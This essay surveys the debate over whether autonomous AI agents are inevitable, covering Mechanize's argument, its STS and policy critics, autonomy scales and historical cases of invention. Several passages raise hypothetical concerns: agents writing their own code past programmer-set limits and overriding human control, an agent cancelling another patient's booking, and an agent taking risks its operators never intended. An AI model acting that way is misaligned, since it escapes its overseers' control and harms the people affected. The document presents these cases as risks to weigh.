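# The claim that AI agents are inevitable, and its critics

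## AI agents, the claim that they are inevitable, and the critics

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out in a changing environment with little human direction. Companies began to market such systems heavily in late 2024. Some developers and commentators now hold that agents able to do whole jobs unaided will arrive whatever firms, governments or voters decide. Many scholars who study technology and society reject that claim, questioning its truth and objecting to the effects of repeating it.

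The plainest statement of the claim that AI agents are inevitable comes from Mechanize, a company that recruits engineers to speed up the automation of work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil write that agents that fully substitute for human labour "will inevitably be created". They argue that if one firm builds assistive tools instead, another will build the agents, because the agents will be so much more useful. This claim is stronger than a forecast. A forecaster who gives such agents a 90% chance accepts that they might never be built, while Barnett and colleagues allow only for delay. A columnist in NDTV Profit makes the weaker claim that the "genie is out of the bottle" and that market forces will make it difficult to slow adoption.

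### Three criticisms

Critics reply that calling AI agents inevitable helps make them so, serves firms that resist regulation, and hides decisions people are still making.

One criticism of the inevitability claim is that it is self-fulfilling. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the belief that society will be transformed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. It argues that this belief creates competitive pressure to build AGI first. A firm that regards its rival's success as certain has a reason to spend more and move sooner, and the rival, seeing the spending, draws the same conclusion. If AGI then arrives, the people who predicted it will look right, although their prediction helped cause it.

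According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, talk of AGI lends AI a "veneer of inevitability" and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this sort of influence in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. They used stories about AI's past and future to argue for particular kinds of regulation, and described the alternatives as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

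*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays on AGI by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It argues that both men present the decisions of particular firms, with particular investors and incentives, as a historical logic "that no one chose and no one can reasonably oppose". Leach writes more bluntly that the goal of building all-purpose AI results from choices by people in powerful positions at a small number of companies.

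Some of these criticisms could be right even if others are wrong. People can profit from a true claim, so showing that its proponents have an interest in it is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, recommends little more than such a check in Discover Magazine (2024), where he advises readers to notice who calls AI inevitable and why. There is also a slight tension between the criticism that the claim is self-fulfilling and the criticism that it hides decisions, because if the belief has already set every competitor racing, each of them may have less to decide.

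### Agents, tools and five levels of autonomy

Companies use the word "agent" loosely. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found it applied to everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. The four researchers, all at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, propose their own definition: "Computer software systems capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments." In a non-deterministic environment, the same action can have different results, as when a shop runs out of stock or an email goes unanswered. Nobody can list every step beforehand, so the system has to work out a plan that fits the circumstances. An ideal agent asked to help with a scientific paper would break the request down by itself, fetch highly cited papers, gather background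 from the internet and then draft an outline from what it had found.

Tool AI, by contrast, answers, predicts or assists while a person decides and acts. A tool might list three flights for a person to choose from, while an agent would buy one. The Japan Times' *From advisers to autonomous 'agents,' how AI could reshape society* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction in different terms, though it calls both kinds of AI agents. "AI as adviser" gives recommendations to a human who stays in charge, and "autonomous AI" takes control itself. The commentary opens by saying that agents are coming "whether we are ready or not", but treats the kind of agent as the biggest open question. A writer can evidently take the arrival of agents for granted and still think that people choose how autonomous they are.

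Autonomy also comes in degrees. At each higher level of the scale that Mitchell and colleagues adapted from earlier work, the software does a little more of a task such as moving a dentist's appointment.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | The dentist's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Human: everything | The model drafts a message to the surgery; the user edits it and sends it |
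| 2. Router | Selects between paths that a programmer wrote | Human: how each function works. System: when it runs | The model sorts incoming mail; messages from the surgery trigger a reminder, the rest go to the inbox |
| 3. Tool call | Determines how a function runs, including the details to feed into it | Human: what functions to perform. System: how | The model calls the calendar function and fills in "Thursday, 3 p.m., 45 minutes" |
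| 4. Multi-step agent | Keeps selecting the next step, and determines when to stop | Human: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | The model checks the calendar, writes to the surgery, reads that Thursday is full, offers Friday and stops once the surgery confirms |
| 5. Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | System | The surgery takes changes only through a website for which the agent has no function, so the model writes a program that operates the site, and runs it |

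A simple processor is tool AI, and a multi-step agent is clearly an agent. Routers and tool calls fall somewhere between, and how to classify them depends largely on whether a person approves the action before it takes effect.

The step from the fourth level to the fifth differs from the others because it removes a limit set by the programmer. A multi-step agent can use only the functions on the programmer's list, so it cannot make a payment without a payment function, but an agent that writes its own code can add one. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building agents that write their own code because, they argue, complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control.

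Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in two ways. Their scale puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top, which coding agents do routinely. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that one such agent had more than 5 million weekly users in June. Elsewhere they give a narrower definition, which covers only systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The narrower definition fits their worry better, because no human keeps control of an agent that can run its own code beyond limits people set in advance. Under that definition, a coding agent in a sealed workspace is not fully autonomous as long as the workspace stays sealed.

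Timaite and Castelle (2025), two social scientists at the University of Warwick, object to the whole idea of such a scale. In *Agents without Agency*, they argue that agency, like a reputation, is a standing people grant to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a quantity inside a model. They think no system could attain "full autonomy", and they add that talk of "increasing agency" can help companies shift blame onto their products. Much of the scale is still usable if they are right, because whether a person or a program makes the final decision on a payment is a fact about the arrangement between them, and one can record it without settling what agency is.

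### Who the critics are, and what they write about

Much of the criticism draws on science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science and technology shape social, political and economic forces and are shaped by them. STS scholars have long opposed technological determinism, the family of views that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that STS and neighboring disciplines have "conclusively rejected" determinism. But this is not enough to refute the Mechanize essay, because Barnett and colleagues rely heavily on economic incentives, which STS scholars themselves count among the social forces that shape technology.

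The critics also come from outside the history and sociology of technology. Fisher and Severini work in a department of government. Eisikovits, like Mitchell and colleagues, comes from AI ethics. AI Now and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, are policy institutes.

The critics' subjects range from AGI to technology in general. Fisher and Severini, AI Now and *The Compulsory Imaginary* mainly discuss AGI. Leach and Eisikovits write about AI as a whole, as does Paris (2026) in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, whose examples range from email features to university contracts. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) also covers AI as a whole, and criticises institutions in healthcare, policing and finance for deploying it as though this were "inevitable rather than a political choice". The University of Sussex's *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO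 think‑piece* is broader still, and calls for less deterministic thinking about all technology.

Few critics write specifically about agents, and most of those who do have a different complaint. Von Thun (2026), in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, fears that a handful of firms will control the agents people come to rely on. Timaite and Castelle dispute the vocabulary. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that calling large models intelligent agents is a misconception, and that the models are primarily a means for people to use information that other people have accumulated. A critic can take that view and still accept that products built on the models work. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* (2026) allows for this position by separating judgements about how well a model performs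 from criticism of the system around it, and denies that doing so concedes anything to hype.

A critique of predictions about AGI therefore needs a further argument before it applies to agents. Software that reschedules appointments or pays invoices does not need general human-level intelligence, so doubts about AGI barely affect its prospects. The point about hidden decisions applies more easily, because someone has to choose the level of autonomy each time a firm releases an agent.

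### What is already in use

AI agents are already in use. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, August 2026) reported that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. On 2 December OpenAI said that its always-on personal agents, which it calls dots, were available on the $20-a-month ChatGPT plan. The user still confirms every payment, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

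It is harder to tell how much authority organisations give agents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, found that 83% of organisations used agents for lower-risk internal tasks and 41% let them make or approve material business decisions. In a November study of large US companies by PYMNTS, a business publisher, 89% used agents but only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act independently. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and EY sells advice on the subject, so the gap between 41% and 20% may mean little. Both surveys did find that many more organisations use agents than delegate authority to them. The remaining dispute is about agents that act without a person's approval, take over whole jobs or write their own way past the limits people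 gave them.

### The bearing on alignment

That further step matters most to people who work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A fully autonomous agent might secure the Thursday slot at the dentist's by cancelling another patient's booking, which would follow the user's instructions in a way the user didn't intend. The columnist in NDTV Profit imagines a costlier case, in which an agent told to maximise returns takes risks its operators never intended.

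Alignment difficulty is how likely alignment is to fail for a particular kind of system, given the methods and time available. Mitchell and colleagues give some reason to think it depends a good deal on the kind of system. They argue that inaccuracy in the underlying model leads a tool-calling system to pick the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent the errors compound from one step to the next, and in a fully autonomous one they may produce outcomes "wholly unaligned with human goals". Mitchell and colleagues base this argument on published research and product descriptions, and did not measure how often agents fail at each level of autonomy.

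If highly autonomous agents are inevitable, as Barnett and colleagues argue, somebody will have to align them, however hard that proves. The critics' view implies that people could instead stop at a lower level of autonomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the same criticism of writing on existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. It credits determinist accounts with identifying hard physical and technical constraints on future systems, but faults them for underplaying how individuals and institutions could change the course of events.

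It is unclear whether the critique of inevitability bears on how hard alignment is or only on whether anyone has to solve it. Deciding not to build an agent does not make it easier to align if someone builds it anyway. However, if confident predictions speed up the race to build agents, they leave less time for safety work.

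## What it means to call a technology inevitable

People use the word "inevitable" for several different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another. Barnett and colleagues, for instance, write that banning some technologies and pursuing others "will only delay the inevitable". This is a claim about what happens eventually, with no deadline, so no amount of waiting could refute it. If by 2050 nobody has built an agent that can replace an accountant, the claim's defenders can reply that 2050 was too early. A claim with a date can turn out false, and it is more useful to a government, since a law that delays a technology for 20 years may be worth passing even if the technology arrives in the end.

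People also use "inevitable" without distinguishing a broad kind of technology from a particular design. It is hard to imagine a future in which nobody sells software that can book a flight, but much easier to imagine one in which such software has to ask the user before it pays. Customer demand for some kind of agent is good evidence that companies will sell agents, but poor evidence that they will sell fully autonomous ones.

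Barnett and colleagues argue that if one firm holds back from building agents, another will build them. This shows at most that no single firm can prevent agents. When people at a concert stand up to see better, one person sitting down doesn't restore the view, but everybody sitting down does. A defender of the inevitability claim has to add that firms and governments could not act together, or that acting together would not work.

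Finally, some people who call an outcome inevitable mean only that it will happen if nobody acts. In a video lecture in October 2025, the US senator Bernie Sanders said everybody agreed that AI would transform the country, and warned that it could destroy perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years. He then proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a national health-care system that would cover people who lost their jobs. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls Sanders's view of AI "wholly deterministic". That seems a fair description of how Sanders treats AI's arrival but not its effects, since he would have no reason to propose a shorter week if he thought the harm would come whatever anyone did.

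### A test for inevitability

The most demanding sense of the word can be made exact. Take a technology, described closely enough that people would agree on whether it exists, and a date. List the policies that people could feasibly adopt, including doing nothing. For each policy, estimate the probability that somebody builds the technology by that date. The technology is inevitable by the date if the probability stays near 1 under every policy on the list:

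P(someone builds it by the date | policy) ≥ 1 − ε, for every feasible policy

Here ε is a small allowance for accidents, such as a war that destroys the chip factories. A reasonable value might be 0.05.

Suppose fully autonomous agents have a 95% chance of existing by 2035 if governments do nothing, and a 60% chance if the main AI-producing states sign a treaty against them. The agents are likely either way, but they are not inevitable, because the treaty would raise the chance of avoiding them from 5% to 40%. If the treaty would lower their chance only to 93%, they would be close to inevitable. To be inevitable, a technology must also be likely. If a technology has a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 without a treaty and a 39% chance with one, the treaty would barely affect it, but it isn't inevitable because it probably won't arrive by then either way.

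We can't tell from a single forecast how much a treaty would reduce the probability of AI agents. Suppose a forecaster puts that probability at 95% without a treaty and thinks there is only a 2% chance of a treaty. If a treaty would cut the probability to 60%, her overall forecast is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 94%. If it would cut the probability only to 93%, her overall forecast is about 95%. The two forecasts are nearly the same, although governments could do far more to prevent agents in the first case. A 94% forecast therefore doesn't show that a treaty would be pointless, since it may be high mainly because the forecaster expects nobody to sign one.

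The answer can also change with the date and with who is acting, as another set of invented figures illustrates.

| Policy | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 95% | 99% |
| One firm abstains | 95% | 99% |
| One large country bans the agents | 88% | 98% |
| The main AI-producing states enforce a treaty | 60% | 96% |

On these figures, the agents are inevitable by 2060 but not by 2035, and no single firm can change the outcome for either date. Someone who says "you can't stop this" and someone who says "of course we can" could both accept every number in the table.

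Whether a technology is inevitable depends largely on which policies are considered feasible. If the list includes only policies that governments will probably adopt, almost anything likely will count as inevitable, even when governments could prevent it but don't intend to. If the list includes policies nobody could carry out, such as destroying every computer, almost nothing will count as inevitable. A sensible list contains policies that particular people have the power to carry out with sacrifices they could bear, and estimates of what those policies would achieve allow for cheating. A defender of the inevitability claim could still meet this standard, for example by showing that states could not detect violations of a treaty, but showing that no government currently wants a treaty isn't enough.

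The test allows for constraints on what people can do. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), the technology researcher danah boyd defines determinism as "if x, then y", and says that rejecting it does not mean believing that any future is possible. She argues that new technologies and laws make some futures easier to reach and others harder, much as chemotherapy changes a patient's prospects without determining the outcome.

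### What determinists believe

Technological determinism combines two ideas, that technology follows its own course and that it changes society. The inevitability claim depends only on the first. A person can believe that agents would transform office work and still deny that anyone has to build them.

The political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea of self-directing technology in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He explained how people lose control of things they have made without assuming that machines have wills. In what he called reverse adaptation, people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests, for example, may start to teach what those tests can measure. Winner also described a technological imperative, by which a technology works only if people rebuild its surroundings, as they built roads and filling stations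 for the car. People make decisions at every stage of these processes, but each decision limits the options for the next.

Bruce Bimber, a political scientist, distinguished three senses of determinism in a 1990 essay on Karl Marx. Nomological determinism holds that, given the past and the laws of nature, technology and society can take only one course. Normative determinism holds that people have let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical judgement, so that technology appears to run by itself. Some writers also use the word for unintended consequences, the effects of technology that nobody foresaw or controlled. Bimber argued that only the nomological sense should be called determinism, because people can give up a norm, and unforeseen effects are evidence of uncertainty rather than necessity.

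Only nomological determinism would guarantee that a technology passes the policy test. If companies build agents because their directors rank efficiency above everything else, a law or a change of values might alter what they build. Such a change may be very difficult, but how difficult it would be has to be estimated.

In *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008), STS scholar Sally Wyatt distinguishes four kinds of technological determinism. Descriptive determinism is an account of how technology and society actually change. Methodological determinism is the research habit of beginning the study of a society with the tools available to it. Normative determinism is the concern that large technical systems have escaped political accountability. Justificatory determinism is the use of technology as an excuse, as when a manager tells staff that new software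 leaves no choice but to cut 50 jobs. Dotson (2015) extends the criticism of determinism as antidemocratic to "permissionless innovation", the view that companies should be free to release new products without asking first.

Critics of the inevitability claim are most concerned with Wyatt's justificatory kind. The manager's excuse could still be true, and one can check it by looking at the alternatives, such as keeping the 50 people and serving more customers.

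### How people shape technology, and when it gets harder

The best-known rival to determinism is the social construction of technology. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out the approach in the 1980s, using the history of the bicycle. They first identified the social groups the bicycle mattered to. Athletic young men saw the high-wheeled "ordinary" of the 1870s as fast and daring, while many women and older men saw it as dangerous. Pinch and Bijker called these differing meanings interpretive flexibility. Each group had its own problems with the bicycle, and each problem called for a different design.

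The argument ended in what they called closure, when the groups settled on a low bicycle with wheels of equal size. The air tyre helped to bring this about. Its makers had meant it to reduce vibration, but sporting cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem, and many people found the tyre ugly. Then riders on air tyres began to win races, and the sporting cyclists accepted the tyre as a way to go faster. On this account, people had to agree on what a bicycle should be good at before the low bicycle could win, so it did not win simply because it was better.

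*Ethical Issues*, an entry in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, gives the core idea of the approach as "things could have been otherwise". The bicycle's history supports that idea about its design, but gives much weaker support to the idea that nineteenth-century Europe could have gone without bicycles altogether. A case study of how firms came to sell agents that ask before paying, rather than agents that don't, would have the same limitation.

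The historian Thomas Hughes proposed technological momentum as a position between determinism and social construction. In his account, the people around a young system largely shape it. As the system grows, it acquires trained staff, specialised machinery, and organisations with an interest in its survival, and becomes much harder to redirect. Hughes studied the German chemical industry, where engineers learned to combine hydrogen with other substances at high pressure to make ammonia. After the First World War they had skills and expensive equipment in need of a use, so they turned to making methanol and then to making petrol from coal.

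Momentum means that the result of the policy test can change over time. A government may be able to redirect a technology easily while a few laboratories are working on it, but only with great difficulty once hospitals and banks have reorganised their work around it. As fewer policies remain feasible, a technology that was not inevitable can become so. A lack of alternatives today therefore does not show that there never were any.

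### The case for taking determinism seriously

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of criticism, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe observed in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He proposed using it instead for a family of claims that give more weight to technology's tendency to develop by itself or to its power to shape society. *Why do we need social singularity?*, which draws on Dafoe, contrasts a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, with a weaker one that accepts influence in both directions but gives priority to technical momentum. Evidence that society influences technology refutes the strong form but is consistent with the weaker one.

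Dafoe also argued that determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale at which they look. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. A historian studying that year will find luck, lawyers and personal ambition, and may conclude that events could have gone differently. But one studying the whole century will notice that people would still have had telephones if Bell had fallen ill. Dafoe attributes such large-scale regularity to economic and military competition.

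Winner, a critic of runaway technology, had already criticised constructivists from another direction. In a 2001 essay he granted that their methods helped to reconstruct past choices, but called their concepts "distinctly impotent" for illuminating present ones. Zachary quotes this 25 years later and says nothing fundamental has changed. He wants scholars to try deterministic analysis as a thought experiment, so that they pay more attention to the limits that technological systems impose.

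In *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Keller, a self-described technodeterminist, rejects their conclusion. Keller thinks it "obviously correct" that a society's way of producing things predicts much of its character. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and have to agree on when to drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat more or less alone. But Keller objects to Barnett and colleagues' image of humanity as a stream running down to a valley floor. Much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers, some of it miles above the sea, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much of modern technology.

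The Amish are a weaker example than Keller suggests. They have rejected cars for themselves but have not stopped anyone else from building them, so they are evidence that a community can decline a technology, which Barnett and colleagues could accept. Keller's argument from path dependence, the tendency of early events to shape later ones long after the original causes have gone, is better. Britain was bound to lose its empire, Keller says, but Canada and Australia became independent gradually, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Even someone who is certain that a technology will arrive therefore has reason to care how it arrives. Keller accepts that slowing technology down also does harm, including deaths that self-driving cars could have prevented, and asks Barnett and colleagues to argue for speed on its merits.

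### Will people eventually build everything possible?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful claim about the long run, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not specify a date or particular designs. For example, crossing an ocean by air is a basic capability that either an airship or an aeroplane can provide.

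The conjecture applies only if technological development does not effectively stop, so it does not establish by itself that anything is inevitable. However, if governments banned fully autonomous agents but kept funding research on chips, software and robotics, development would not have effectively stopped, and the conjecture would imply that somebody would eventually get the banned capability. A critic who believes that a selective ban could last forever has to reject the conjecture. She might argue that states can keep one capability off limits while pursuing thousands of others, as long as methods of detecting violations improve at least as fast as methods of committing them.

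A critic can also accept the conjecture and still favour a ban. Bostrom himself, in *Superintelligence* (2014), recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, because the order of arrival can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. He is also cautious about whether technology will transform humanity. Fisher and Severini report that he made this conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond any human's, being feasible. He considered both likely but thought neither could be guaranteed in advance.

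### Rival readings of history

Fisher and Severini call this cautious position "weak transformationalism". Strong transformationalists think the transformation is certain. They include Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who in 1983 published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor at Google. Weak skeptics accept long-range prediction but dispute the transformationalists' models, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions. Fisher and Severini argue that these camps disagree chiefly about the history of technology and how to interpret it, and that technical knowledge of AI won't settle the disagreement.

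Fisher and Severini's clearest example is the disagreement between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Both accept that an individual technology tends to follow an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil thinks each technology builds on the last, so that successive S-curves get steeper and together produce exponential growth. Modis thinks overall progress is itself an S-curve and that people are living near the middle of it, where it looks exponential. The two curves are hard to tell apart until growth slows. Fisher and Severini do not think the S-curve has proved a reliable guide either. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but about 92% of people in the United States now use the internet.

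They trace the wider dispute to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether people could recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. On the last question, they contrast Kurzweil's claim of exponential progress with economic research which suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years as new ideas become harder to find. That estimate dates from 2020 and describes research by people, so it does not settle what happens if AI systems take over part of the work.

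Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that cover centuries, but less so about agents, which a company can test without deciding which curve history follows. Their three questions also leave out what governments could do, so someone could give Kurzweil's answer to all three and still think a treaty would hold. Vinge added the point that bears most directly on policy in 1993, when he wrote that superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first.

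## The case that autonomous agents will be built whatever anyone decides

The Mechanize essay makes the fullest recent case that nobody can prevent autonomous agents from being built. Barnett and colleagues argue mostly from the history of technology and turn to AI only near the end.

1. People invent technologies soon after it becomes possible to do so, and societies with similar problems arrive at similar technologies.
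2. People can give up a technology for good only if something else does nearly the same job at nearly the same cost.
3. A machine can, in principle, perform any task that a person performs.
4. Nothing else does the job of an agent that replaces a worker, because every tool needs a person to use it, and that person's time limits what the tool can achieve.
5. Countries that refuse advanced AI will quickly fall far behind those that adopt it.
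6. So somebody will build agents that replace workers, and people can affect only when.

Few critics dispute that machines could in principle do any human task, and a handful of exceptions would barely weaken the argument. The other premises are more doubtful.

Barnett and colleagues call a machine fully autonomous if it finishes a job without human effort. A cleaning robot could meet that definition and replace a cleaner, yet be unable to write its own code or leave the building. It would not be a fully autonomous agent in the sense that worries Mitchell and colleagues. Someone could therefore have a reason to build the robot without having a reason to remove its limits.

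### Do people invent things as soon as they can?

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran one in England a month later. Barnett and colleagues add Bell and Gray's rival telephones, and quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who held that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once need explaining.

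Such cases are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary. Suppose five teams work independently on an invention, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If one team gives up, the chance falls only to 94%, so a firm that abstains achieves very little. But if a law or a loss of funding cuts all five teams' chances to 10% each, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

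We can't learn from the history of simultaneous discovery how much a measure of that kind would achieve, because nobody was trying to stop Hall and Héroult from making aluminium. The history shows that several people could make the same discovery, but not that nobody could have stopped them. The record is also one-sided, because Merton could count discoveries made by one person or by two but had no way to count those that people could have made and didn't.

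Lack of money can delay a feasible invention for years, as it did the jet engine. Whittle patented his design in 1930 but let the patent lapse in 1935 because he could not afford the £5 renewal fee and the Air Ministry declined to pay it.

Barnett and colleagues' other historical evidence comes from societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' civilisation had been separate from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigated farms, street grids, dyed cotton, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved independently into much the same camera-like organ.

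Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replies in *Technocalvinism* with the example of the Aztecs, who had no carts. His title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God settles before a person's birth whether that person will be saved. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable animals. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push a handcart, and because the Inca loaded their llamas instead of harnessing them. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long.

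The missing carts are a serious problem for the view that people adopt technologies as soon as they can. They are less of a problem for the claim that competition forces adoption, since the Aztecs' neighbours had no carts either, and the Spanish brought them once the isolation ended. A defender can also point out that Mexico eventually got the wheel. Drago answers that a thesis is unfalsifiable if its defenders can always ask for more time.

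The word "possible" raises a similar difficulty. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it laborious to use. Cornelius Drebbel demonstrated a submarine in the Thames in 1620, and about 150 years passed before anyone used one in combat. A defender can plausibly say that in both cases the conditions weren't right yet. But if the only sign that conditions are right is that the technology takes off, the claim that technologies take off when conditions are right could never be wrong.

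In one case Barnett and colleagues estimate the conditions separately. They infer from the revenue of the chip-maker Nvidia that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained the model. But that computing power existed because customers had chosen to buy a great many chips, and Drago lists other decisions that contributed. Google published the design behind modern language models when it could have kept it secret. Donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although, by Drago's account, most people there did not expect it to succeed. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but Barnett and colleagues could accept even a large effect, because they allow that people influence timing.

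Drago also argues that very few researchers can advance the most capable models, and mentions that one of them reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta. If talent is that scarce, there are fewer independent teams than the aluminium case suggests. If the example above had two teams instead of five, losing one would cut the chance of success from 75% to 50%.

Other critics emphasise moments when a great deal depended on one person. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. A different judgement might have led to nuclear war. But a war would have prevented AI by wrecking the societies that build it, and few people who call agents inevitable would deny that a catastrophe could stop them. So Petrov's decision is poor evidence that a society could forgo one technology while it continues to develop others.

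Only a more modest version of the historical premise survives. Once the parts of a technology are available and several groups have reason to assemble them, one group can't prevent the technology from being built by holding back. The history of invention has little bearing on whether a rule could bind all the groups at once.

### Giving up a technology that nothing can replace

Barnett and colleagues argue that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas are substitutes for it, while nuclear weapons have no substitute. They also cite Britain's attempt in the early 19th century to keep its industrial machinery at home, which failed when smugglers took the designs abroad. They accept human cloning as an exception so far, but argue that it proves little because its benefits would take decades to arrive. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick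 and overwhelming advantages, but can't forgo it.

Drago notices that the claim has narrowed. At first it was that technologies in general emerge almost by themselves, but now it is that only decisive ones are certain to emerge. He also suspects that the argument is circular, because it judges whether a technology was decisive by whether people developed it.

The suspicion is partly fair. The claim would be false if people permanently gave up a technology that had quick, overwhelming advantages and no substitute, but it is hard to decide which technologies qualify. A proper test would ask engineers and generals in a given year which inventions promised the greatest advantages, then check 30 years later whether people had given any of them up. Barnett and colleagues chose their cases knowing how each had turned out, so the cases can only illustrate the rule.

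Silk is a difficult case for people who argue that autonomous agents will be built whatever anyone decides. China kept silk production secret from the West for centuries, on pain of death, even though silk had no substitute and anyone who learned the secret could have made a fortune. The monopoly eventually broke, and China made silk throughout, so the case shows that a state can slow the spread of a valuable technology for a very long time, but not that the world can do without one.

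Drago's best point is that a technology with no substitute when it is young may have one 40 years later because people paid to develop it. For decades solar and wind power could not compete with coal. Governments subsidised them anyway, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply as they made more of it, and renewable power now competes with fossil fuels on price. Drago puts renewables at close to half of all electricity production. That is too high for the world as a whole, where their share was about a third in 2024, but the fall in price is undisputed. Many countries that could not have given up coal in 1980 without going short of electricity can now consider it.

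If so, a defender of the inevitability claim has to show that nobody could create a good enough substitute for agents, not just that none exists today. The comparison with energy does have a limit. A customer who switches from coal power to solar gets the same electricity and loses nothing, but an employer who hopes to stop paying wages does lose something by buying a tool that still requires the employee.

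### What it costs to keep a person involved

Barnett and colleagues argue that tools are no substitute for autonomous agents by comparing a cleaner who has a better vacuum or a robotic arm with a robot that does the whole job. Even with the better vacuum, every room still needs a cleaner, while a manufacturer could make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already made a more general version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about bottlenecks. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a program and a clerk take ten minutes to process an invoice, and the clerk's check takes five of them, a program that did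 its part instantly would only double the number of invoices they could handle. If the check took one minute of the ten, the limit would be tenfold. As the software gets faster, the clerk accounts for a larger share of the total time, and the gain from removing the clerk grows.

Keeping a person involved can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players left most moves to the programs and selected among their suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, players were increasingly losing through human errors, some as trivial as a misclick. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance.

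Gwern was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that powerful AI could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always have the software display its answer instead of acting on it. Gwern agrees, but doubts that this would satisfy customers, because people want directions only as a means of reaching their destination.

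Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. Let T be the set of things a tool can do, all of which amount to reporting an answer, and let A be the set of things an agent can do. An agent can also just report an answer, so A contains T. If V is the value of the result to the user, then

max V over A ≥ max V over T

because nobody can do worse by choosing the best option from a larger set. Gwern notes one condition, that the agent has enough data to learn when it should not act.

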